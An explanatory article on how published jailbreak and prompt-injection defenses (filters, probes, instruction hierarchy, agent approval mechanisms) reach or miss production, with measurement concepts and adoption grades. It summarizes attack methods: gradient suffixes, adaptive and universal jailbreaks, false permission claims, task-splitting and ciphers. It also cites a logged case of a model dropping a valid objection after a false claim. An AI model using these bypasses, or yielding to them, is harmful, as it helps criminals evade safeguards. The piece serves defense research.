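# Why most published jailbreak defenses are never adopted in production

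## Jailbreak defenses and what putting one into production means

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn from vast amounts of text to continue a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers then train them further to answer helpfully and to decline certain requests, such as those for help with malware or a biological weapon. This further training works less well against determined users than with ordinary ones, so since about 2023 researchers have published many defenses to supplement it. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists more than forty "guardrails", not counting defenses that work by prompting or retraining the model. Companies have publicly confirmed using only a few of them.

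A defense is in production when it runs on live requests from a product's users and can change what they receive. A good benchmark score is not enough, and neither is shadow deployment, in which a company runs the defense on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them.

### One request, from prompt to account

Suppose a biology student asks a chatbot why her cell cultures keep dying. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of three models, gives one of the fullest public accounts of what happens to such a request. OpenAI kept the design it describes for the later and stronger GPT-6 Astra.

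Before the model receives the student's question, the application joins it to a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users normally do not see. Defenses that add instructions, or that rewrite or scramble the user's text, work at this stage. When one of Anthropic's classifiers detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can immediately add instructions to the system prompt to steer the answer.

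A filter then checks the input. A filter is a separate model or rule that checks prompts, answers or both and can block them. Many papers call it a "guardrail" or "classifier". OpenAI first runs a fast topical classifier that only picks out messages about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. It would not pass on a question about tax forms, but it might pass the student's question to a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. That model places the generated answer in a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls in a high-risk class. In this arrangement, which engineers call a cascade, a check that needs little compute covers all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more.

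Safety training teaches the model itself to refuse harmful requests. An activation probe is a very small classifier that runs while the model generates its answer. Its input is the model's activations, the long lists of internal numbers the model produces at every token.

Chatbots show an answer as the model writes it, so a filter that waits for the full text leaves the user with a blank screen, while one that does not wait may let through part of a harmful answer. For the two more capable models of the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI pauses the display if the activations suggest that harmful content is coming. A separate check then examines the content, and the stream either resumes or ends. According to OpenAI's help pages, the user sees a notice that the request needs additional safety checks, sometimes an offer to retry with a faster and weaker model, and then either the rest of the answer or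 the line "This content can't be shown". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes an "exchange classifier" that scores the answer in small batches of tokens, each time together with the prompt, because some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question.

The last layer covers more than a single request. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer, and may then tighten the blocking, restrict access or ban the account. If the system marks a run of the student's biology questions as risky, it can apply extra checks to every request from the account for a while, whatever the subject. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report lists comparable measures: real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response.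 There is little published research on this layer. In Wang and colleagues' classification of guardrails, for example, the widest unit of analysis is one conversation.

### The families of defense

Surveys usually sort defenses by stage. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, has six stages, from training to a guard on the finished output. Sorting by mechanism is more useful for understanding adoption, because the mechanism largely determines what a defense costs and who can install it.

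The simplest mechanism is to add text to the prompt. RPO, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, automatically searches for a string that, when added to the prompt, makes the model resist a set of known attacks. This doesn't change the model itself.

Safety training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Circuit Breakers, also from 2024, trains a model so that the internal states that precede a harmful answer break down and the answer derails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve defenses, classifies it as a training defense, whereas Wang and colleagues classify it as a defense that acts while the model runs. Both classifications are right, and other families of defenses also overlap.

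Filters screen a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model that reads an answer together with its prompt and assigns it to a risk category. Much cruder filters use keyword lists, or measure how improbable a text is to catch the gibberish that some automated attacks produce. A few filters are reasoning models that write out an analysis before each verdict.

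Activation probes judge the model's internal values instead of its text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the arithmetic. In the simplest version, the probe multiplies the activations x at each of n tokens by a learned list of weights w, averages the results, adds a constant b and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ( b + (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n )

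If the score exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Averaging scores across tokens can miss one harmful passage in a long prompt, so Kramár and colleagues propose the MultiMax probe, which uses only the highest-scoring tokens. Probes also suit the first stage of a cascade. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases at both ends of the scale and send those in between to a language model. Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe and escalates suspicious exchanges.

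Another family of defenses alters or repeats the prompt. SmoothLLM makes several copies of it, changes characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them and takes a vote on the answers. The method assumes that a few typos will break a machine-generated attack string but leave a harmless question understandable. It requires several runs of the model for each question.

DataSentinel, which uses a hidden test signal, tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the detector doesn't repeat the key, the text has evidently taken control of it, and the system flags the text. This makes sense for a web page or an email, which shouldn't contain instructions for the model. But a user's own prompt consists of instructions, so the method is of little use against jailbreaks.

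### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

DataSentinel defends against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in material the model reads to turn the model against its user's wishes. For example, an assistant that reads its user's email might find an instruction in a stranger's message to forward private files. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and gets the model to violate the developer's policy. Nasr and colleagues describe jailbreaks as mostly producing content that is harmful to the public, and prompt injections as hurting particular users through leaked data, altered files or emails they never meant to send.

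Researchers nonetheless often test both attacks together, for decent reasons. Nasr and colleagues regard the two as instances of the same older problem in machine learning, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make a model misbehave. The same search methods work for either attack, and developers commonly train filters on known examples of both.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection call for different tests. Nasr and colleagues used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, for jailbreaks, and mainly AgentDojo, in which a model carries out simulated office tasks with tools, for prompt injection. They tested only two of their twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection, so a headline about "twelve broken defenses" is mostly about prompt injection. The terms also overlap. OpenAI reports the two attacks under separate headings,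 but it also uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's attempt to override the system prompt, which is much closer to a jailbreak.

### What the measures mean

A hypothetical test shows how the usual figures relate. A team testing a chatbot with a new filter picks fifty harmful goals and tries four attack prompts from a public list for each, making 200 attempts. Ten attempts produce a harmful answer, and together they achieve eight of the goals.

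The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. Here it is 5% if counted by attempt (10 of 200) and 16% if counted by goal (8 of 50), and a percentage given without explanation in an abstract could be either. Wang and colleagues also compute a "pass guardrail rate", the share of attacks that the guardrail lets through whether or not the model then refuses. This measures the guardrail separately from the model behind it.

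The team then sends 1,000 legitimate requests, and the filter blocks 20 of them. Its false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that it blocks, is 2%. Live traffic isn't labelled as legitimate or hostile, so a company may report the flag rate instead, as Cunningham and colleagues do. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that a defense blocks, rightly or wrongly. As long as attacks are rare, it is roughly an upper limit on the false positive rate.

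A team can partly choose how many false positives its filter produces, because it can move the threshold. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around the cybersecurity requests it wants Claude Fable 5 to refuse. The classifiers block many benign requests inside this margin so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and Anthropic made the margin wider for this model than for earlier ones. OpenAI has made a similar choice with Astra. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), a note it published shortly before the model's release, the extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

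Utility is how well the system does its ordinary work with the defense in place. If the team's chatbot completes 80 of 100 normal tasks without the defense and 76 with it, utility has dropped from 80% to 76%. Wang and colleagues measure utility by the false positive rate, which is reasonable for filters. But a defense that scrambles prompts could make the answers worse without blocking anything.

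All the attack figures so far come from a static evaluation, which tests a defense against a fixed list of attacks written before the defense existed or without regard to it. In an adaptive attack, someone designs or optimizes the attack against the particular defense. Say a skilled tester learns how the team's filter works, watches which prompts it stops, and rewrites them until 45 of the 50 goals are achieved. The success rate by goal is now 90% instead of 16%, for the same filter. If one strategy accounts for all 45, the tester has a universal jailbreak, one that gets past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a subject area. OpenAI and Anthropic direct much of their red-teaming (authorized attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses) at finding universal jailbreaks.

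Nasr and colleagues hold that only the adaptive figure is evidence of robustness, since a real attacker will adapt to whatever defense is in place. They grant that filters are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The static 16% is therefore a fair estimate for attackers who copy prompts from a forum, but it is nearly useless for predicting how often more patient attackers will succeed.

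### Who adopts, and how far

A model developer, a cloud provider or an application builder can make the decision to adopt a defense. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic controls the weights and the servers, so it can install a defense from any family, though some of the work is repeated for each model, as when OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers. A cloud provider hosts models and can sell filters alongside them, as Google does with Model Armor. An application builder, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot, usually sends text to somebody else's model and gets text back. It can add instructions, alter prompts, and filter inputs and outputs, but it cannot retrain a closed model or read its activations, which is why Wang and colleagues mark defenses that require either as needing "white-box" access. A builder that runs a downloadable model on its own machines has nearly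 all of the developer's options but also takes on the developer's costs.

Even an application developer that installs no defenses of its own has some part in the defense pipeline. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier for each end user to their traffic, so that OpenAI can act against one abuser without cutting off the whole application.

Adoption also comes in degrees, and it helps to keep four grades apart:

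- Shipped much as published: a company confirms that a live product runs the defense, and the paper gives a close description of what runs.
- Idea shipped in changed form: a live product uses the same principle, but the company has rebuilt the method or combined it with others.
- Offered as an optional product: customers can download the defense or switch it on. How many of them do is a separate matter, and usually unknown.
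- No public sign of use: neither the companies' own documents nor any other public source places the defense in a product.

The evidence for these grades is uneven because companies choose what to disclose. OpenAI says the safeguards chapter of its GPT-5.6 card is a public summary of an internal report and omits details that might help attackers. A defense may therefore be in use without any public sign of it. Confirmations can also be vague. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "informed" the probes now in Gemini, which leaves open how closely those probes follow the designs in the paper.

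## Which published defenses are in use and which are not

Products from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google now use four of the best-known published defenses, or at least their central ideas: instruction hierarchy training, Constitutional Classifiers, activation probes and safety reminders in the system prompt. Customers can switch on or download several others, such as Microsoft's Spotlighting and Meta's Llama Guard. No known public document confirms that any product uses SmoothLLM, Circuit Breakers, RPO or many other defenses, but this doesn't prove that nobody uses them. Most of the evidence comes from one study of AI agents and from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models.

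### What the developers disclose

OpenAI's best-documented filter is the two-stage monitor that checked the biology student's question. Fast classifiers first check a message's topic, and if any of them flags the message, a slower safety reasoner checks it too. The two more capable GPT-5.6 models have two kinds of topic classifier: a new kind that reads the model's activations, and an updated version of the kind used in GPT-5.5 and earlier. OpenAI says the reasoner is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model anyone can download.

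The answer to the student would probably pass the second stage, since ordinary advice on keeping cells alive is not high-risk. False alarms in the first stage are tolerable because each one leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

OpenAI reports that the two stages of the GPT-5.6 monitor together caught 94.8% of the risky biology cases and 80.6% of the risky cybersecurity cases in a set of deliberately difficult examples. For biology, the monitor caught 87.7% from the prompt and 89.7% from the generated answer. The combined figure is higher, presumably because one successful check is enough. OpenAI took the examples from borderline live traffic, conversations its investigators had collected, and synthetic text. Because these are hard cases, the percentages don't measure the share of real abuse that the monitor stops.

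The monitor is also stricter than the model's own training and withholds some dual-use help (help that can serve both legitimate and harmful ends) from ordinary users. Life-science organizations can apply for looser settings through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research program, but OpenAI still monitors their use and blocks the highest-risk requests.

GPT-6 Astra has both the monitor and the activation classifiers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the two cheaper models in the family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, have the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI announced activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not for Luna, so GPT-6 Luna presumably runs without them. A company can therefore use a defense on one model but not on another that it sells at the same time.

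Instruction hierarchy training, which OpenAI published in 2024, is also in use. It teaches a model to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over text from web pages and tools. When GPT-5.6 operates a computer for someone, OpenAI puts its rules about which actions need the user's confirmation in the system message and relies on this training to make the model follow them. OpenAI has changed the training since 2024, and for recent models it uses an automated red-teaming model called GPT-Red to generate attacks to train against.

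Anthropic has made similar disclosures. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists real-time classifiers among the protections against chemical and biological weapons, with exemptions for approved users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* connects such classifiers to Constitutional Classifiers, a method its researchers introduced in 2025. These filters learn from synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a list of rules about which content to allow and which to block. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with a very broad biology classifier, and Anthropic has since rewritten that classifier's constitution to let more harmless work through. A live product therefore uses the constitution, the defining part of the published method.

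The research papers alone would not have shown whether the system is in use. Cunningham and colleagues call their newer version "production-grade", but their evidence from live traffic comes from a shadow deployment. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, writes that Opus 5 uses the same basic arrangement of probe and classifier for cybersecurity. This account is secondhand but fits the design in the paper. Anthropic also carries its safeguards over from model to model, adjusting what they block. It built Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky cybersecurity exchanges as Fable 5's, except that users may now look for vulnerabilities in source code.

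Anthropic also uses a much simpler defense, which is to include safety instructions in the system prompt on its claude.ai website. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with that prompt than with no system prompt. Self-reminders, a 2023 paper's proposal to surround the user's message with text reminding the model to answer responsibly, work on the same principle. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the company took the idea from that paper, and many people could have thought of it.

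Google's clearest disclosure is about its Gemini probes, which Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind helped shape. The probes' confirmed purpose is to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers' experiments cover only user prompts, not Gemini's answers.

Microsoft and Meta have mostly made their published defenses available for other companies to use. Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, marks text from outside sources, for instance by putting a special character between the words, so that the model can distinguish that text from instructions it should follow. According to Microsoft's documentation, its cloud service, Azure, offers Spotlighting as an optional setting in a filter called Prompt Shields. Meta has released three defenses for download: Llama Guard in 2023; Prompt Guard, a small classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections, in 2024;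 and LlamaFirewall, which combines Prompt Guard with other checks for agents, in 2025. It isn't clear from these releases how many customers use the defenses, or which of the filters protect Meta's own assistant.

### The study of 21 agent systems

The nearest thing to a census covers agents, which are language models that use tools to edit files, run commands or browse the web. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared 59 academic papers with 21 widely used agent products as of April 2026. The products include Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. They looked for five kinds of security mechanism in which people take part, directly or indirectly.

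| Mechanism | How it works | Papers | Products, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope settings | Someone limits the files, tools or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Runtime approval | The agent stops and asks a person before it acts | 5 | 15 |
| Policy specification | Someone writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labeling | Data, tools or agents carry labels that limit what the agent may do with them | 8 | 0 |
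| Intent anchoring | The system compares the agent's actions with the user's original task | 5 | 0 |

One deployed mechanism is Codex's default block on network access, which the user can lift. Claude Code asks before it runs a shell command, and its users can write standing instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start of a session. The 26 add-on security tools that Wang, Li and Tian also examined follow the same pattern as the products, and none falls into the last two categories.

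All this concerns agent security much more than jailbreaks. An approval prompt protects a user whose agent has picked up a planted instruction or made a mistake. It doesn't stop a user who wants the harmful result, because that user will approve it. Scope settings can limit the damage a hijacked agent does to its owner's files, but they don't stop a chatbot from explaining something dangerous. The study did not cover filters and safety training, the main defenses against jailbreaks, because it excluded fully automated defenses.

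Wang, Li and Tian found no product with a mechanism in either the trust labeling or the intent anchoring category, though the two categories include some well-known research. They put CaMeL and Fides under trust labeling. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind and academic colleagues, records what the agent may do with each piece of data or tool and checks before every call. Fides, from Microsoft, labels every input by how confidential and trustworthy it is, then stops untrusted data from influencing sensitive actions. They put MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked and compares the two runs, under intent anchoring.

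Trust labeling scored zero partly because of how the researchers defined it. They counted only labels visible to people using or configuring the product, which excluded the internal data labels in Salesforce's agent platform. A company that built something like CaMeL deep inside its product would also score zero. The researchers relied on public documents, engineering blogs and system cards, and they acknowledge that a product may contain mechanisms its maker hasn't described.

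The zero for intent anchoring may already be out of date. In September 2026, five months after the study's cutoff, OpenAI introduced a monitor for agents in ChatGPT, Codex and one of its APIs. The monitor checks the conversation and the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is going beyond the user's instructions, for example by deleting something without being asked. If the problem looks serious, the monitor can pause or end the conversation, and in some products the user can then read an explanation and decide whether to resume. OpenAI presents this as protection against a misbehaving model, not against prompt injection, and because the monitor runs alongside the agent, a harmful action may finish before the monitor steps in. Still, the central idea of intent anchoring is to compare an agent's actions with what its user wants, and the 21 products include ChatGPT and Codex.

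The count of 14 products for policy specification looks too high. The researchers list 14 production entries for those mechanisms, but three are for Claude Code and two are for Cursor, so the entries cover 11 separate products, about half of the 21.

Wang, Li and Tian conclude that academics concentrate on what industry does not use. Their counts only partly support this. Policy specification has by far the most papers and is common in products, while intent anchoring has exactly as many papers as runtime approval. The mismatch is clearer within policy specification, where four papers let a language model draft the rules and no product does. Five of the fourteen production entries simply give the model its rules in ordinary language and rely on it to follow them, an approach that none of the thirteen papers proposes.

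Some products also come close to published ideas without adopting them. RTBAS, a 2025 design, interrupts the user only when an action looks risky. No product in the study uses it, but Codex similarly approves actions inside a sealed-off environment automatically and asks the user about those that would reach outside. Devin asks its user to approve a plan before it starts, much as the research system ACE does. Public documents can't establish whether developers took these ideas from the papers or reached them by working on the same problem.

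### Sixteen entries, graded

The table below applies the four grades of adoption to the defenses that come up most often in this field, with closely related defenses sharing a row. It also uses a fifth label, "unconfirmed", because "no public sign of use" applies only where somebody has searched for signs of use. Wang, Li and Tian did so for the categories that contain MELON, CaMeL and Fides. There is no comparable search for the defenses marked "unconfirmed", so the label means only that no known document places them in a product.

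| Defense | Family | Aimed at | Year | Grade | Public document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | Filter | Jailbreaks | 2025 | Shipped much as published | Anthropic on Fable 5's biology classifier |
| Instruction hierarchy | Safety training | Both | 2024 | Idea shipped in changed form | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card |
| Activation probes | Activation probe | Jailbreaks | 2016 | Idea shipped in changed form | OpenAI's Astra card; Kramár and colleagues |
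| Self-reminders | Added prompt text | Jailbreaks | 2023 | Idea shipped in changed form | Anthropic's Opus 5 card |
| Spotlighting | Marked-up input | Injection | 2024 | Offered as an optional product | Microsoft's Azure documentation |
| Llama Guard | Filter | Jailbreaks | 2023 | Offered as an optional product | Meta's public release |
| Prompt Guard, LlamaFirewall | Filter | Both | 2024, 2025 | Offered as an optional product | Meta's public releases |
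| Perplexity filters | Filter | Jailbreaks | 2023 | Offered as an optional product | Documentation of Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails |
| Circuit Breakers | Safety training | Jailbreaks | 2024 | Unconfirmed | None known |
| SmoothLLM | Altered, repeated prompt | Jailbreaks | 2023 | Unconfirmed | None known |
| RPO | Added prompt text | Jailbreaks | 2024 | Unconfirmed | None known |
| StruQ, SecAlign | Safety training | Injection | 2024 | Unconfirmed | None known for a product |
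| DataSentinel | Hidden test signal | Injection | 2025 | Unconfirmed | None known |
| MELON | Repeated run | Injection | 2025 | No public sign of use | Wang, Li and Tian |
| CaMeL | Trust labeling | Injection | 2025 | No public sign of use | Wang, Li and Tian |
| Fides | Trust labeling | Injection | 2025 | No public sign of use | Wang, Li and Tian |

Several of these grades are judgment calls. Constitutional Classifiers get the top grade because Anthropic confirms that a classifier with a written constitution is used in Fable 5, although the arrangement of classifiers around the model has changed since the first paper. Instruction hierarchy training might deserve the same grade because OpenAI invented it and still uses it, but the 2024 paper doesn't explain how OpenAI trains Astra. The date for activation probes is that of an early paper on reading a network's internal values with simple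 classifiers, published long before anyone used the technique to stop misuse.

Self-reminders are graded the most leniently. Their grade would drop to "unconfirmed" if grading required evidence that a company had taken the method from the paper.

Perplexity filters measure how improbable a text is, and Nvidia includes one in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for application builders. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to obey instructions only when they arrive through a trusted channel and to treat everything else as data. In 2025, Meta researchers released a model with SecAlign training, but as a research download rather than a product with the defense built in.

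Actual use of a defense "offered as an optional product" varies widely. Wang, Li and Tian note that customers of Amazon's Bedrock service must explicitly attach a guardrail before it takes effect. One bank may do that for its customer-service chatbot while another bank paying for the same service never does.

### What the adopted defenses have in common

Most of the adopted defenses began at a company that builds or sells language models. Instruction hierarchy training comes from OpenAI, Constitutional Classifiers from Anthropic, Spotlighting from Microsoft and Llama Guard from Meta. Probes began as a research tool, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each developed their own as a defense. By contrast, SmoothLLM, RPO, StruQ and DataSentinel come mainly from universities.

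Being developed inside a lab doesn't guarantee that a defense will be adopted, though. Google DeepMind helped create CaMeL and Microsoft created Fides, but neither had appeared in a product by April 2026. Lab origin also doesn't seem strictly necessary, since perplexity filters began in academia. The link between lab origin and adoption may also look stronger than it is, because a company that ships its own invention has every reason to use the published name and link to the paper. When it borrows an outsider's idea, it may describe the result in terms too general to trace, such as "safety instructions contained in the system prompt".

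The adopted defenses also tend not to change the user's prompt or how the main model processes it. A filter or probe monitors the exchange, a system prompt adds fixed text, and training is finished before deployment. None of the adopted defenses scrambles the user's prompt or runs the protected model several times to answer it, unlike SmoothLLM, which does both, and MELON, which needs a second run.

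The confirmed filters also cover a narrow range of subjects. OpenAI's two-stage monitor looks for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested use a constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the Gemini probes are meant to detect cyberattacks. A jailbreak that produces a defamatory article or a phishing email might not trigger any of these filters. Companies may have other filters for such cases, but the ones they have publicly described in detail are for possible catastrophes.

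Finally, companies keep changing the defenses they deploy. Anthropic rewrote its biology classifier's rules within weeks of Fable 5's release, and OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. The deployed systems therefore differ from the ones in the papers, sharing a name or sometimes only a principle with them.

### What silence can hide

Companies say they withhold some information, as OpenAI does in its Astra and GPT-5.6 cards. The omitted material could include whole defenses or only thresholds and test results. Readers outside the company can't tell which.

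Other defenses may never appear in a paper. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that industry may already have useful defenses, not published in the usual academic form, against model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it many times. The same could easily be true of jailbreak defenses. Private defenses would make a comparison of papers with products misleading, because products would contain defenses that the papers don't describe, and the overlap between the two would be harder to see.

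There is even less public information about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counts the safety topics that developers mention in model cards, the documents that accompany such releases. The cards of 288 models mention information security, and those of 256 mention chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Whether a card mentions such topics depends more on who developed the model than on how popular it is. Meta's and Google's cards contain more safety terms than those of Qwen, a large Chinese family of models. Even when a card has a safety section, it often gives only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how the developer tested the model or which attacks break its safety.

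A builder who starts from someone else's open-weight model often can't tell where its refusals come from. If an earlier developer trained the model with Circuit Breakers or a similar method, the builder could be using a published defense without knowing it, which makes adopted defenses harder to count.

Most application builders publish nothing comparable to a system card. A hospital or insurance company could be running SmoothLLM in its chatbot, and outsiders would not know unless it said so. Companies also rarely announce that they tried a defense and dropped it. If a team tests a filter in shadow deployment for a month and rejects it, outsiders cannot tell whether the team tried the filter or never read the paper.

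Public information can also overstate how widely a defense is used. A title that calls a method "production-ready" tells readers that the researchers think it is fit for production, but the method may not be in use. Similarly, a filter's availability for download doesn't show how many companies use it, if any. Even a confirmed deployment may cover only part of a company's traffic. For instance, OpenAI's new agent monitor does not run in the company's older Chat Completions interface, and for some requests through the newer interface it can raise an alert but can't stop the agent.

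### How far "most" and "never" go

There appears to be no census of jailbreak defenses in commercial products, so the share of published defenses that companies have adopted is unknown. In the table above, eight of the sixteen rows show some form of adoption, including seven of the ten aimed at least partly at jailbreaks. A random selection from the literature would almost certainly show a lower rate, because the table covers famous defenses, and some of them are famous because a large company released them.

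The longer list in the survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues has more than forty guardrails, so "most are not in confirmed use" would be false only if public documents showed that products use over twenty of them. The table has only nine named defenses with any adoption, and some of those, such as instruction hierarchy training, are not guardrails in the survey's sense. The available evidence therefore suggests that most are not in confirmed use in live products. That conclusion becomes doubtful if adoption includes every filter that a customer could download, since developers have released many guardrails openly and no one knows who runs them.

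The public record doesn't establish that most published defenses are never adopted. Showing that would require knowledge of private systems and more time to see which defenses are adopted later. Early work on activation probes dates from 2016, and OpenAI introduced its activation classifiers as a new safety system in July 2026. A reviewer in 2020 could have classified probes as research that never reached a product. MELON, CaMeL, Fides and DataSentinel were all only about a year old when Wang, Li and Tian made their count.

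## Matching a defense to the attacker and to whoever must install it

Before measuring anything, a product team reading a defense paper can ask whether people attack its product in the way the defense is meant to stop, and whether the team has the access needed to install it. These questions rule out many published defenses. Some target attacks that seem rare in practice, and others change the model's weights, which a company renting someone else's model can't do.

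### Gibberish suffixes and ordinary sentences

Much of the research concerns attacks like GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a 2023 method that appends a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request. At each step, a program uses gradients to estimate how swapping a token would change the model's chance of complying, then tries the most promising swaps and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues put this at 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries in all, for one 20-token suffix. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so to attack a closed model with GCG, an attacker has to build the suffix on an open model and hope it transfers. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) describes gradient methods as highly effective but possibly unrealistic where access is restricted.

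Suffixes are still a standard target. *Snare* (2026) presents a defense designed mainly for them, on the grounds that attackers can refine suffixes easily and that they transfer well between models. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), the attacker knows everything about the model and the defense, including the detection threshold, but may only append a suffix. A real user of a closed chatbot knows far less but can write anything.

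Adversarial suffixes are at least easy to generate and compare, whereas harm has no agreed formal definition. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues for simplifying research problems so that progress can be measured, but concedes that simplified problems can create a false sense of security.

A defense that works on one attack can miss another completely. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran published attacks against several filters and found that nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter, but which filter worked depended on the attack. In tests with the model Llama 3.1 8B, the filter GradSafe caught 97% of the prompts from an attack that generates readable suffixes and none from an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks. Another filter,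 InjecGuard, caught 17% of the suffix prompts and all of the programming ones.

People who attack chatbots by hand mostly write ordinary sentences. Microsoft's red team reports in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that basic techniques often work as well as gradient methods, and sometimes better. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreak attempts at tasks such as extracting a secret word. Impersonation or a fictional scenario appeared in 696 conversations and automatic attacks in 51, but automatic attacks succeeded more often (23.5% of conversations, against 15.1%).

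In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analyzed 2.2 million real conversations, some from hacking events. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal chat by measures such as vocabulary, predictability and compressibility. But the researchers counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if an automated score rated the user's words as toxic, which would exclude a polite request for malware and might include a crude joke. The conversations also come from older chatbots.

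### What attackers' own logs contain

The most direct public evidence of what criminals type into AI tools is *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), an analysis by Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor log prompts on the user's machine. Some attackers accidentally exposed their logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), and Talos collected them.

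Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Usually the user claimed to have permission, for example by saying they owned the target system, or described the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty. Others split a job into harmless-looking parts. In one case, a model objected that a bulk-mail operator was writing to people who had never signed up. The operator replied that the recipients were former users of the site, and the model dropped its objection, although the names of the mailing lists contradicted this.

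The sample has serious limits. Talos calls it a "significant corpus" but doesn't give the total number of logs, users or requests, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The report presents about ten cases, one of them without a transcript. All of them concern cybercrime or security testing, so they provide no evidence about requests for biological weapons or hate speech. People who leave their logs exposed may also be less careful than other attackers, and some of these users were probably legitimate researchers. Several models asked for proof of authorization, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website. After being refused, one attacker switched to an uncensored model, which no defense on the original product could have prevented.

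Google, which can observe misuse of its own model, Gemini, has reported similar behavior. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers who posed as competition students or security researchers. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a state-linked group that used an invented expert role, which Google calls a simple form of attack.

Attackers can run complex operations with simply worded prompts. Hephaestus, a toolkit in the Talos report, divides an intrusion among more than a dozen specialized agents, none of which has the whole plan. Talos found little or no sign that the models resisted. A filter that judges each request separately would probably miss such an operation too. By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers increasingly use autonomous multi-agent systems.

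The style of attack also depends on the defense. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most from experienced red-teamers who were attacking deployed safeguards. Of these 28, 19 use ciphers to hide the text. Presumably people turn to ciphers when plain claims stop working. A team adding its first filter should therefore expect mostly plain language at first, while a company that already has strong filters for weapons questions should expect more elaborate disguises.

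Claims of permission are a particular problem for text filters, because a criminal and a professional tester can send exactly the same words. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. Verifying users, as OpenAI does for life-science organizations, addresses this problem more directly than trying to interpret the prompt better.

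### Everything harmful or a few subjects

A team must also decide how much to block. A broad filter covers everything the company's policy forbids, from harassment to malware. This suits the variety of things users attempt, but the filter's categories have unclear boundaries. For example, a novelist may need a violent scene, and a nurse may need to know what dose of a drug is fatal.

A narrow filter covers a few subjects where a single successful attack could contribute to a catastrophe, such as biological weapons. Its designers can write detailed rules, and most users never ask about these subjects. The stakes can also justify blocking some legitimate requests from those who do. But the filter leaves every other kind of misuse to the model's own training.

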